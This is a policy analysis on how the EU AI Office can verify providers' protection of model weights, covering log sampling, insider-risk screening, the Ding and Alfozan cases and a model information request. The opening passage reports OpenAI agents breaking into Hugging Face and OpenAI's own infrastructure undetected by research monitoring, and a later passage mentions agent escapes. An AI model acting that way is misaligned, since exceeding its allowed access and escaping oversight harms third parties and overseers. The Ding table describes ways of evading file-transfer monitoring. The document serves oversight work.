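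OpenAI also decided what the researchers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The researchers' report puts the formal start at 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts only after the researchers pointed out in their second internal report that the data were incomplete. Wijk and colleagues praise the company for its openness, and it did more than it had to, but outsiders noticed the gaps and needed a third visit to fill them.

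OpenAI's monitoring did not quickly connect the incident to Hugging Face either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) argues that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had suitable monitoring in production but not where the incident began. The Office should ask about logs and alerts for research and production systems separately.

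### Why the Office should choose the sample

The systems that store a provider's model weights can produce millions of log entries a month, so the Office will usually have to examine a sample. If the provider picks ten days from a 180-day log, it can leave out every day that shows a security problem. It may also leave those days out unintentionally, by choosing days on which the logging worked well.

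Suppose a thief took a terabyte over 20 of those days, at 50 GB a day. If the Office picks ten days at random, the chance of picking at least one day of the theft is 1 − C(160, 10) / C(180, 10), or about 70%. The provider does not know which days the Office will pick, so it cannot prepare only those. Even if the sample includes a day of the theft, the Office may not recognise it, because the thief's reads may look ordinary.

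The provider should first send the Office an entry count and a hash for each day's log. The Office then picks the days it wants to inspect, and the provider sends the full entries for them. If someone has edited an entry in the meantime, the hash will no longer match. A matching hash proves only that the log has not changed since the provider sent the hash, and the log could already have been incomplete at that point.

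The Office can add days it has reason to suspect, such as holidays, days when logging failed and the weeks before an authorised employee left. Hours outside the provider's working day also deserve attention, because the BRICKSTORM intruders copied virtual machines mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is night for much of the United States.

A provider worried about names and network details in raw logs can replace them with labels, as in a red-team report, provided that each person or server keeps the same label throughout. A provider that has signed the Code can hardly object to sampling in principle, since the Code already requires signatories to supply a larger number of random samples from model evaluations when the Office asks. That rule does not cover security logs, but its purpose, to let the Office interpret results independently, applies equally to them.

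Under Article 14(5) of the implementing regulation, the Commission treats a document as not received if it is unusable or contains malware. Files from a real intrusion may well contain the intruder's software, so the provider should agree on a safe method of transfer before the deadline.

### Live feeds and logs switched off for the Commission

Article 14(4) of the same regulation lets the Commission define how, and for how long, a provider shares "real or near real-time information" through a programming interface or similar means. A live feed of records of access to model weights would leave little time to edit them before the Office had its own copy.

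The Office probably could not use Article 14(4) to demand a permanent feed of access logs in a request for information. The article covers how information is sent, not when a provider must supply it, and the regulation is based on the AI Act's provisions on model evaluations and fines, not on Article 91, which covers requests for information. A permanent feed would also give spies a new target, because it would show who can access the model weights and when. Daily hashes of the logs would give much of the same protection against later editing and reveal almost nothing to a thief.

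Article 2(3) allows the Commission, when it evaluates a model under Article 92, to require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This is reasonable because a provider that could watch the tests might adjust the model to them. But under Article 2(2) the Commission's access can extend to the weights and the infrastructure hosting the model, so there could be a period during an evaluation when someone could read the weights without an entry in the provider's log.

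A spy who learned the dates could use that period, and a later investigator might mistake the gap in the logs for tampering. The words "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise. The provider could stop logging the evaluators' questions and the model's answers but continue to record large transfers of data from the weight storage. The Commission could log its own access, and both sides could sign a note recording the start and end times and the accounts concerned. If the provider later has to explain missing entries, it can produce the note, and the Office can check its own log for the same hours.

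## Insider-risk programmes

Providers can't use access logs to tell a spy from an honest engineer with the same job, so they run insider-risk programmes, which combine checks on staff with limits on what any one staff member can do.

The Code of Practice names only some parts of an insider-risk programme. In the table, time to revocation means how long the system keeps granting a person access after they stop needing it.

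| Part | Place in the Code | Figures to request |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Appendix 4.4(1) | Share of people with access whom the provider has checked, date of the oldest check |
| Training on insider threats | Appendix 4.4(2) | Concerns that staff reported in the past year |
| Limits on who can reach the weights | Appendix 4.3(1) and 4.3(4) | People with direct access at the end of each month, highest number on any day |
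| Two-person approval | Not named | Requests, refusals, emergency bypasses |
| Monitoring of staff behaviour | Not named, though 4.5(6) covers detection tools on networks and devices | Alerts about people with access, share that someone investigated |
| Integrity tests | Appendix 4.5(4) | People tested, people who reported the test |
| Leaver procedures | Not named | Median and longest time to revocation |
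| Case files | Not named, though 4.5(7) covers security incidents | Cases opened and closed, by type and outcome |

Every Security Goal must cover insiders, so a signatory cannot simply ignore the parts of an insider-risk programme that the Code leaves out. If a signatory does not use two-person approval, the Office can ask what else stops an authorised engineer acting alone from copying the weights.

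### Background checks and false identities

The Code calls for checks on a broad group of people, including contractors, people who "might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights, and those who run the systems that manage access. But it does not specify what a check must contain, whether the provider must repeat it, or what should follow from a bad result.

In an ordinary background check, a screening company compares the applicant's details with records of education, past jobs and criminal convictions. This can reveal a false degree or a conviction for fraud, but not a spy with a clean record. It also may not show that the applicant is the person whose records the company searched.

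North Korean workers have exploited the second weakness on a large scale. In July 2024 the American security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one as a software engineer. He had passed a background check and four video interviews using a real American's stolen identity, and the company caught him when his laptop began loading malware. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for hosting such workers' laptops at her home in Arizona, so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies.

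Most of these North Korean workers seem to want to earn salaries for their government, but some also steal. In June 2025, American prosecutors said that one scheme had given someone abroad access to technical files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to get and keep remote jobs at large technology companies.

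The Office should ask the provider how many people it has never met in person have access to the weights, and how it matched each of them to an identity document. The Office should also ask whether contractors' staff went through the same checks.

### What security clearance fails to catch

A provider may add that some of its staff hold government security clearances. Clearance investigations go much deeper than a private employer's checks usually can, but several well-known spies held clearances for years.

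Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed a lie-detector test in 1994, and the FBI did not arrest her until 2001. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years before he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, so even a perfect check at recruitment would have missed him. He passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991.

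Nobody knows how many spies clearance has deterred or how many remain undiscovered, so these cases do not show how often it fails. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the difficulty of screening with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, who take a fairly accurate lie-detector test. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees also fail. But if they set it so that only about 40 innocent employees fail, eight of the spies pass.

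### Sixty false alarms for one spy

The same problem affects any screen for something rare, including software that looks for unusual behaviour. Suppose one of a provider's 3,000 staff is a spy, and a screen catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 2% of honest people. On average, it would flag about 60 of the 2,999 honest staff, and it would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the spy.

A person the screen flags is therefore probably innocent. The chance that they are the spy is about 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 60), or 1.3%. The provider can investigate all 60 or so, but it cannot reasonably dismiss anyone based on the flag alone.

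Screening is much more useful when fewer people can access the weights. The table assumes that the spy is among the people the provider screens.

| People screened | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged person is the spy |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 1.3% |
| 300 | 6 | 12% |
| 50 | 1 | 45% |

The assumption is reasonable for a state attacker, which would try to recruit someone with access. But even in the group of 50, the screen misses the spy one time in five. Repeating it every year helps less than it seems, because a spy who passes one year will probably pass the next.

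If a provider claims that its monitoring "detects insider threats", the Office should ask for the number of alerts, the number of confirmed cases and the results of any tests with simulated theft. If a programme has produced no alerts, its alert threshold is probably too high to catch anyone.

### Fewer people, and two at a time

Limiting the number of people with access also reduces the number a state can usefully recruit. The Code calls for such limits but sets no maximum.

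The trend is more informative than a single figure. If 120 people had direct access in January and 45 in June, the provider should explain what happened to the other 75. Some may now use the model through a protected interface that prevents them from copying the weights, which is an improvement. Others may have moved to an administrators' group that the provider didn't count.

With two-person approval, an engineer who wants to copy the weights enters the file, destination and reason. The storage system releases the file only after a second authorised person confirms from their own account. The control works against a lone spy if the second person examines the request. If an approver confirmed 400 requests in a year, refused none and took a median of 20 seconds, the approvals are weak evidence of scrutiny.

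The Office could pick ten approved copies and ask why each was needed and whether the file went to the destination named in the request. It should also ask whether any approver reports to the person making the request, and who can bypass approval in an emergency.

### How Linwei Ding got past Google's controls

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took confidential files for more than a year before the company found out. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes Google's controls and how he got past them.

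| Google's control | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| Software that monitored and logged certain file transfers | Copied text into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account |
| Access limits on sensitive files | Used the access he had for his job |
| Badge readers at building entrances | Had a colleague scan his badge while he was in China |
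| Ban on outside work directly related to Google's business | Did not disclose his roles at two Chinese start-ups |
| Interview about a suspicious upload | Signed a statement that he had deleted all copies, without mentioning more than 500 earlier files |

A Google security manager testified that the copying and pasting removed information identifying the material as Google's (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). The files Ding took described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, and did not include model weights. Copying text into notes would also work for research methods, but not for a weight file of several terabytes.

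According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose duties related to them. But Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. The Office can avoid such disputes by asking for counts of people with access, exported from the storage system.

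The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. Google noticed another upload in December 2023 and interviewed Ding on 8 December. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer later that month, according to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first one.

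Google could reconstruct the theft because its logs went back far enough, but it missed an opportunity by not running the full search until three weeks after the interview. When a provider finds one unauthorised transfer by someone with access to the weights, it should search all of that person's logged activity before accepting a promise to delete the files.

A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September he was sentenced to 12 months less a day and two years of supervised release, and ordered to repay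 more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* That article gives his fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

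The partial acquittal makes the case poor evidence of what an intelligence service can do. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet it went undetected for more than a year at a company with extensive monitoring. A trained spy would probably have avoided the investor presentation that exposed Ding.

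### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of using a hidden device to intercept conversations. OpenAI had found the device on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room that had no security camera (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

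These are allegations, and his lawyer says the alleged conduct would be out of character. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that the complaint does not allege spying. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia.

A standard background check would probably not have raised concerns about Alfozan. His LinkedIn profile listed a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and internships at Meta and Microsoft, according to The National's *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'* (2026). A check for debts might also have found nothing, since he earned $385,000 a year and had received $2.2 million in equity, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

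The engineer's use of company tools may have offered an earlier warning. The FBI alleges that he spent about a month, until 16 September, asking an AI agent about meeting-room calendars, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. It is unclear whether those questions triggered an alert. A specialist team found the device during a search for surveillance equipment. Appendix 4.2 requires similar inspections for unauthorised devices at data centres and "other sensitive working environments". The Office should ask whether a provider's inspections include meeting rooms where staff discuss how to protect the weights.

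The case also shows why a provider should explain how long it took to revoke access. OpenAI restricted Alfozan's access in stages and coordinated his dismissal with the FBI, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). Cutting off a suspect at once can warn them, so a delay of several days may be deliberate. If so, the provider should be able to show that it watched the person closely and removed any access to the weights before other access.

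### Integrity tests, leavers and case files

The Code does not say which of two kinds of test it means by "periodic personnel integrity testing". In recruitment, an integrity test is usually a questionnaire about honesty, which a trained spy can answer well. A more useful test imitates a spy's approach to staff. For example, a fake recruiter offers them money for technical details, or a supposed colleague asks for a copy of the weights without approval.

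If 28 of 40 people report a message from a fake recruiter within a day, the provider learns how quickly honest staff raise the alarm. The other 12 are not necessarily disloyal, since some may have ignored the message, and a spy would probably report it to avoid suspicion. The results are therefore better evidence of training than of loyalty. They are also much better evidence of training than a list of people who watched a video.

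Leaver records should cover contractors and people who change teams, as well as people who leave the company. The longest time taken to revoke access is more informative than the median, because the median can be one hour even if one engineer kept access for 26 days. For people with access to the weights, the Office should also ask what changes when they resign. Ding gave notice ten days before his last day, which is long enough for a thief to copy a lot.

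Case files record what raised suspicion, what investigators checked, and who decided to close the case. The Office can start with case totals, then choose a few closed cases to read with names removed.

The same tools can be used against critics. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). The researchers disputed OpenAI's account and worried that employees would find it harder to discuss AI safety. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, so the Office should ask how investigators separate suspected theft from protected reporting. It should also not treat a high number of leak investigations as a sign of good security.

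### Personnel records and the law

A provider may have fewer records than the Office expects because the law stopped it from collecting them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a private employer process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it, and the rules differ between member states. American law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, with some exceptions.

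Employers in Europe can monitor staff within limits. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that courts must consider whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, works councils also have a say over technology that can monitor employees. The AI Act bans most systems that infer employees' emotions, so a provider could not normally use one to look for spies.

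Data protection is a weaker reason for withholding existing records from the Office. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data when EU law obliges it to, and an Article 91 request creates such an obligation. But both the Office and the provider must limit the data to what is necessary. The Office rarely needs an engineer's medical history or credit report to judge whether the provider checks people before giving them access.

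Most of the figures in this section can be reported without names. Where the Office needs to follow individuals, the provider can replace their names with labels, as it would in an access log, and give the date of each check, approval and removal of access. The data would still not be anonymous, because the provider can identify each person, and an outsider might be able to do so in a team of five. The GDPR will often not apply to the provider's own records on American staff, but other privacy and employment laws may.

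### The burden on foreign-born staff

Insider screening can flag foreign-born staff more often than others, because they are more likely to have relatives and bank accounts abroad and to travel there. In the earlier example, a false-alarm rate of 2% across 3,000 staff produces 60 false alarms. If 1,000 of those staff are foreign-born and all 60 false alarms fall on them, their rate is 6%. AI developers depend heavily on foreign-born staff, and a programme that drives them away could do more harm than many thefts.

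The United States had a similar experience with the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that its Justice Department began in 2018. Several cases against academics collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it had encouraged suspicion of people of Chinese origin.

Foreign ties can create a real risk because some states threaten relatives at home, but nationality is a very poor test for that risk. Even if the one spy were certain to be among the 1,000 foreign-born staff, each would have a 99.9% chance of being innocent. A check limited to foreign-born staff would also have missed Ames, who was born in Wisconsin.

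A provider can avoid much of this unfairness by basing checks on access. Everyone who can read the weights then goes through the same vetting and is subject to two-person approval. The provider can also give staff a confidential way to report pressure from a foreign government, and promise that they will not lose their jobs for asking for help. An engineer whose parents have received threats has little reason to come forward if the likely result is dismissal.

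## Writing the request and judging the whole reply

Before it asks for any report, the AI Office should ask a provider which systems hold the weights and which attackers the provider plans for. Once the provider has answered, it cannot choose a scope or an attacker to suit what its auditors and testers found.

### A model request

The request below contains everything Article 91(4) requires. Its dates are examples.

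> **Request for information under Article 91 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (AI Act)**
>
> To: [provider]
> Model: [name and versions]
> Date: 1 October 2026
> Legal basis: Article 91(1). Article 91(5) obliges you to reply.
>
> The Commission is assessing whether you protected this model's weights adequately against theft between 1 January and 30 June 2026, as Article 55(1)(d) requires.
>
> **Part A: What your evidence covers (reply within 10 working days)**
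>
> 1. Every place that held the weights in that period, including backups, checkpoints and suppliers' systems, with the operator of each.
> 2. The attackers your security was meant to stop, including their number, budget, time and starting access, and whether they could recruit your staff or your suppliers' staff.
> 3. For each log of access to the weights, the retention period, the date of the oldest surviving entry, and an entry count and hash for each day.
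> 4. All certificates, audits, red-team exercises and insider-risk reviews that covered any place in item 1, finished or not, with their dates and exclusions.
>
> **Part B: Whether your controls worked (reply within 25 working days)**
>
> 5. The full report of each exercise, review, audit or certificate in item 4, with drafts, the contract and the current state of every finding.
> 6. The number of people with access at the end of each month, approvals and refusals of requests to copy the weights, the time taken to revoke access, alerts and their outcomes, and the results of integrity tests.
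>
> For anything you do not supply, state whether it does not exist, you have no copy, or a law forbids disclosure, and name the law.
>
> The Commission will choose days from the logs in item 3 and request the full entries for those days in a separate letter.
>
> Under Article 101, the Commission may fine you up to 3% of your annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

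The log entries need a separate letter because Article 91(4) requires a request to specify the information and set a period for providing it. A promise to choose later which days' entries to request does not meet either requirement.

The AI Office titled its first requests, dated 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. A provider could misread that title as permission to ignore the letter, because a company may decline a "simple" request about AI systems. The model request therefore leaves out the word "simple" and cites the duty to reply.

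Some deadline rules in the European Commission's implementing regulation apply, by their wording, to periods set under the AI Act itself. A period starts on the next working day, so a provider that receives this request on Thursday 1 October has until 15 October for Part A. The provider can ask for more time before the deadline passes if it gives reasons. A digital file counts as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges it, so a file sent on the last evening may count as late.

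### Raw records, redacted copies or supervised viewing

A provider can hand over original records, send copies with some details hidden, or let officials read a document without keeping it.

| Form | Best use | Drawback for the Office | Danger to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Log entries for the days the Office chose | Needs people and software to analyse them | A leak exposes real accounts and servers |
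| Redacted copies with consistent labels | Audit and red-team reports, personnel figures | Cannot see whether a hidden detail matters | A leak still reveals the weaknesses |
| Supervised viewing | Network plans, instructions for exploiting an open flaw | No copy to reread or show to an expert | Officials may remember or note down details |

Article 78 of the AI Act requires those who receive information to keep it confidential, but it gives providers no general right to refuse a request. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, the Commission must protect trade secrets, including source code. Article 78(2) allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" and requires them to secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it.

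Providers can make a serious case based on that paragraph. "Strictly necessary" is a higher standard than the "necessary" in Article 91, and a description of every unfixed flaw in the systems that store a model's weights is among the most dangerous documents a company has. The Office sent its security questions to about ten companies, so one break-in at the Office could give a spy the weak points of all of them. In May 2026 a journalist asked whether the Commission was preparing safeguards in case it gained access to new models. Its spokesman said only that it would take the necessary precautions, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

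The Office can answer that it cannot check a conclusion without the evidence behind it, and that secrecy under the Act has limits. Margoni and King (2026) read Article 78 together with the EU's trade-secrets directive, which allows some disclosures in the public interest, and conclude that transparency and secrecy condition each other. A more pessimistic analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can invoke trade secrets with little proof and that merely asserting confidentiality often blocks access. It presents "strictly necessary" as a limit on disclosure, though in Article 78 the phrase limits what authorities may request. Its concern about unproven claims is still a good reason to demand a ground for each redaction.

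Articles 8 and 9 of the implementing regulation cover redaction at a later stage, after the Commission has sent a provider preliminary findings. That provider may then see the file, which could contain its competitors' documents. Unredacted versions normally go only to outside lawyers and experts whom the provider has named. The Commission can require a document's owner to justify each claim of secrecy and describe each redaction. If the owner does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. These redactions protect documents from third parties, so a provider cannot use the rules to justify redacting a report it sends to the Commission. A provider can save time by preparing two copies at the start, an unredacted one for the Office and a redacted one for the file.

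Article 14 requires digital transmission with a qualified electronic signature and allows registered mail or hand delivery only in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission directs providers to submit documents such as incident reports and Model Reports through its EU SEND platform. None of these rules gives a provider the right to offer supervised viewing instead of a copy, so the provider and the AI Office have to agree on it.

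The Office should accept supervised viewing only for the few pages that someone could use as instructions for breaking in. It should still get a hash of each document it views and a written agreement that it can come back to view it again. If it later issues preliminary findings, it must give the provider every document they mention, which is difficult if it never had a copy.

### An invented reply

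Northmere is an invented company, and so is its reply to the model request. It names as its attackers "criminal groups, insiders and state-affiliated actors". It then supplies:

- an ISO 27001 certificate for its chat product and API, which does not cover the training cluster;
- an outside audit of weight storage from March, with two findings still open: seven administrators can each export weights without a second person's approval, and a backup program's account can read every checkpoint with a password unchanged since 2024;
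- a report on a red-team exercise from 4 May to 26 June, in which four testers started with an ordinary employee's account and failed to copy a dummy weight file, with suppliers and physical entry out of scope;
- access logs, which it keeps for 180 days;
- a description of its insider-risk programme, with background checks, training and two-person approval "for every copy of the weights", but no integrity tests.

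Each document is genuine, and a hurried reader might be impressed.

Northmere suspended log deletion when the request arrived on 1 October, and its oldest entry dates from 4 April. It has therefore lost the logs for 93 of the 181 days in the first half of 2026, so the remaining logs are weak evidence that nobody copied the weights in that period.

### Using one record to check another

The Office can find most of the reply's problems by comparing its parts. The insider-risk programme supposedly requires two approvals for every copy of the weights, yet the auditor found seven people who can export them without anyone else's approval. That finding is still open, so the claim about "every copy" is wrong. Northmere should correct it quickly.

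The Office can use the backup account to check the logs. Suppose the backup program reads the weights once a night. There were 88 nights from 4 April to 30 June, so if the log shows 91 reads by that account, Northmere has three extra reads to explain. The Office cannot make this comparison for the first three months, although the account had the same old password then.

If the testers' attempts to open the dummy file are missing from the log for May, the Office should doubt the rest of the log. It should also ask whether the testers knew about the backup account. If they did not, their failure to open the file is little evidence that a thief who found the account would also fail.

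Finally, Northmere lists the training cluster among the places that held the weights. The certificate omits the cluster, but this matters less because the audit covers it.

### Five documents with the same blind spot

A supplier maintains Northmere's storage hardware, and its technicians can enter the building and replace disks. The certificate does not cover the supplier's controls. The auditor accepted the supplier's written assurances, and the red team was not allowed to approach the supplier. The logs record which accounts open files, so they would not show someone carrying a disk out of the building. The insider-risk programme covers only Northmere's own staff.

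A reader may feel that five favourable documents make a theft very unlikely to go unnoticed. Suppose each has a 50% chance of exposing a given weakness. If they really are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5^5, or about 3%. But now suppose that 20% of weaknesses involve the supplier, where none of the five can find anything:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5^5 = 0.225

The chance of missing a weakness is then 22.5%, about seven times as high. A sixth document with the same gap would only reduce it to about 21%. These figures understate the risk from a state attacker, which looks for the route nobody has examined instead of choosing one at random.

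The Office would learn more from one test of the supplier than from several additional certificates. Northmere could give a tester a technician's badge and a spare disk and see how far the tester gets. If its disks are encrypted, it should also show that no technician can reach the keys.

### What the package supports

The table applies the evidence to three attackers: the €1 million group that the Code defines, an ordinary state operation (RAND's OC4) and a top-priority one (OC5).

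| Evidence | €1 million group | Ordinary state operation | Top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Some support for the product's routine security | Very little | None |
| Audit | Good support where the auditor found no fault | Two open routes for anyone who gains the right account | None against unknown techniques |
| Red-team exercise | Moderate support against outsiders | Weak, since the testers could not use suppliers or enter buildings | None |
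| Logs | Would probably show a careless theft after 4 April | Could miss a slow theft or one before April | None, since such an attacker might falsify them |
| Insider-risk programme | Some support, except for the seven administrators | Weak, since nobody has tested how staff respond to recruiters | None |
| Whole package | Partly supports the claim | Does not support it | Does not support it |

Even the first column should be read with caution. The four testers put in 32 person-weeks, while four months of work by ten professionals is about 170. The Code also requires the Security Goal to cover insiders, and any of the seven administrators could take the weights alone. The Office can therefore doubt Northmere's protection even without considering foreign intelligence services.

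Northmere may have strong controls that it did not mention, so the lack of support in the other two columns does not prove that a state would succeed. But Northmere has claimed to plan for "state-affiliated actors", and the Office can fairly ask how large an operation it means and which evidence supports the claim.

### Signs of an evasive reply

Some replies are technically accurate but avoid the question. The following signs justify a closer look:

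- The question concerns weights and the answer concerns "our products" or "customer data".
- The provider describes its rules in the present tense when the request asked about January to June.
- It reports "no evidence of theft" without saying how far back its logs go.
- It gives a percentage, such as 99% of machines monitored, but not a list of the rest.
- It sends a summary and does not mention that a full report exists.
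- It claims secrecy for an entire document when only a few pages are sensitive.
- It sends 2,000 pages that nobody requested, without an index.
- The same vague sentence answers several different questions.

None of these proves bad faith, since a lawyer can produce most of them by accident. The provider may also not know the answer. Henna Virkkunen said that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

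The best response to a vague answer is a narrower question. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions asking how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, and how the companies had changed their security practices in response. It is hard to answer a question about the number of incidents by describing company culture, and a second vague answer reveals much more than the first.

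### What the Office can do next

For Northmere, the Office could begin with a structured dialogue. It might ask when the two findings will be closed, who can access the accounts of the supplier's technicians, and whether the next red-team exercise will include those accounts.

If the information is still insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The evaluation can go beyond the model itself, because one permitted purpose is to assess whether the provider meets its obligations. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can ask for every level of access that employees have, so an evaluator could use an engineer's account to check what it gives access to.

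It is less certain that an evaluator could test the supplier's building or try to recruit an administrator, because Article 92 concerns access to a model and the Commission has no power to inspect model providers' sites. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the firms that know AI developers' networks best will have such contracts. A provider can also object to an expert who does not meet the criteria.

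The next step has a surprising gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but that point does not mention Article 55, where the cybersecurity duty is. To make Northmere repair its weight storage, the Commission would probably have to use one of these routes:

- Request mitigation measures, after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level.
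- Accept commitments that Northmere offers during a structured dialogue and make them binding, for instance to end exports by one person by a fixed date.
- Seek a fine under Article 101 for breaching Article 55 itself.

The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. Withdrawal is a poor remedy for weak storage security, because the model stays on the provider's servers, where a spy can still copy it. It makes more sense as pressure on a provider that refuses to fix problems. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures before proceedings begin, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to an infringement.

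The Office need not rush to stronger measures, because each request for information restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. Some critics want it to move faster. An open letter summarised by Uuk calls for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and for the means to verify what providers declare about themselves.

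The Commission may soon open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that it planned to do so that month or in January. The proceedings would concern the summer's incidents, which involved escaped models, not stolen weights. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

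### Whether the Office has the staff

About 35 to 40 people supervise the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, reports 37. Virkkunen said in a reply to the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole Office, as quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports 38 additional people, but that is so close to the unit's size that it may describe the existing team.

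According to Virkkunen, most of these staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA provides support. This suggests they can read an audit or a log, but it does not show that anyone there knows how an intelligence service recruits an engineer.

A rough calculation suggests that reading the reports is manageable. If ten providers each send 20 documents of 60 pages, the Office receives 12,000 pages. If two people read every page, at 100 pages a day each, the reading takes 240 person-days, or eight weeks for six people. Those six would be about a sixth of a unit that also covers biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The estimate excludes analysing logs, checking the answers against each other and writing follow-up questions, which would take longer.

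Outside estimates of the staff needed are much higher. Eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gives a figure of more than 150. Such groups usually favour stricter enforcement, but the Office's trouble hiring is well documented. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, as tportal reports, and EU salaries compete poorly with those at AI companies. In 2025 at least two of the Office's staff moved to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had started with more than twice the Office's funding, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

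The Office can therefore probably judge a few replies well, but would struggle to verify ten as thoroughly as claims about state attackers require. It could first examine log samples from the providers whose models a state would most want. Outside experts could do some of the work, but Article 92 provides for them only in evaluations, and the Office has to understand a reply before it can decide whether to begin an evaluation.
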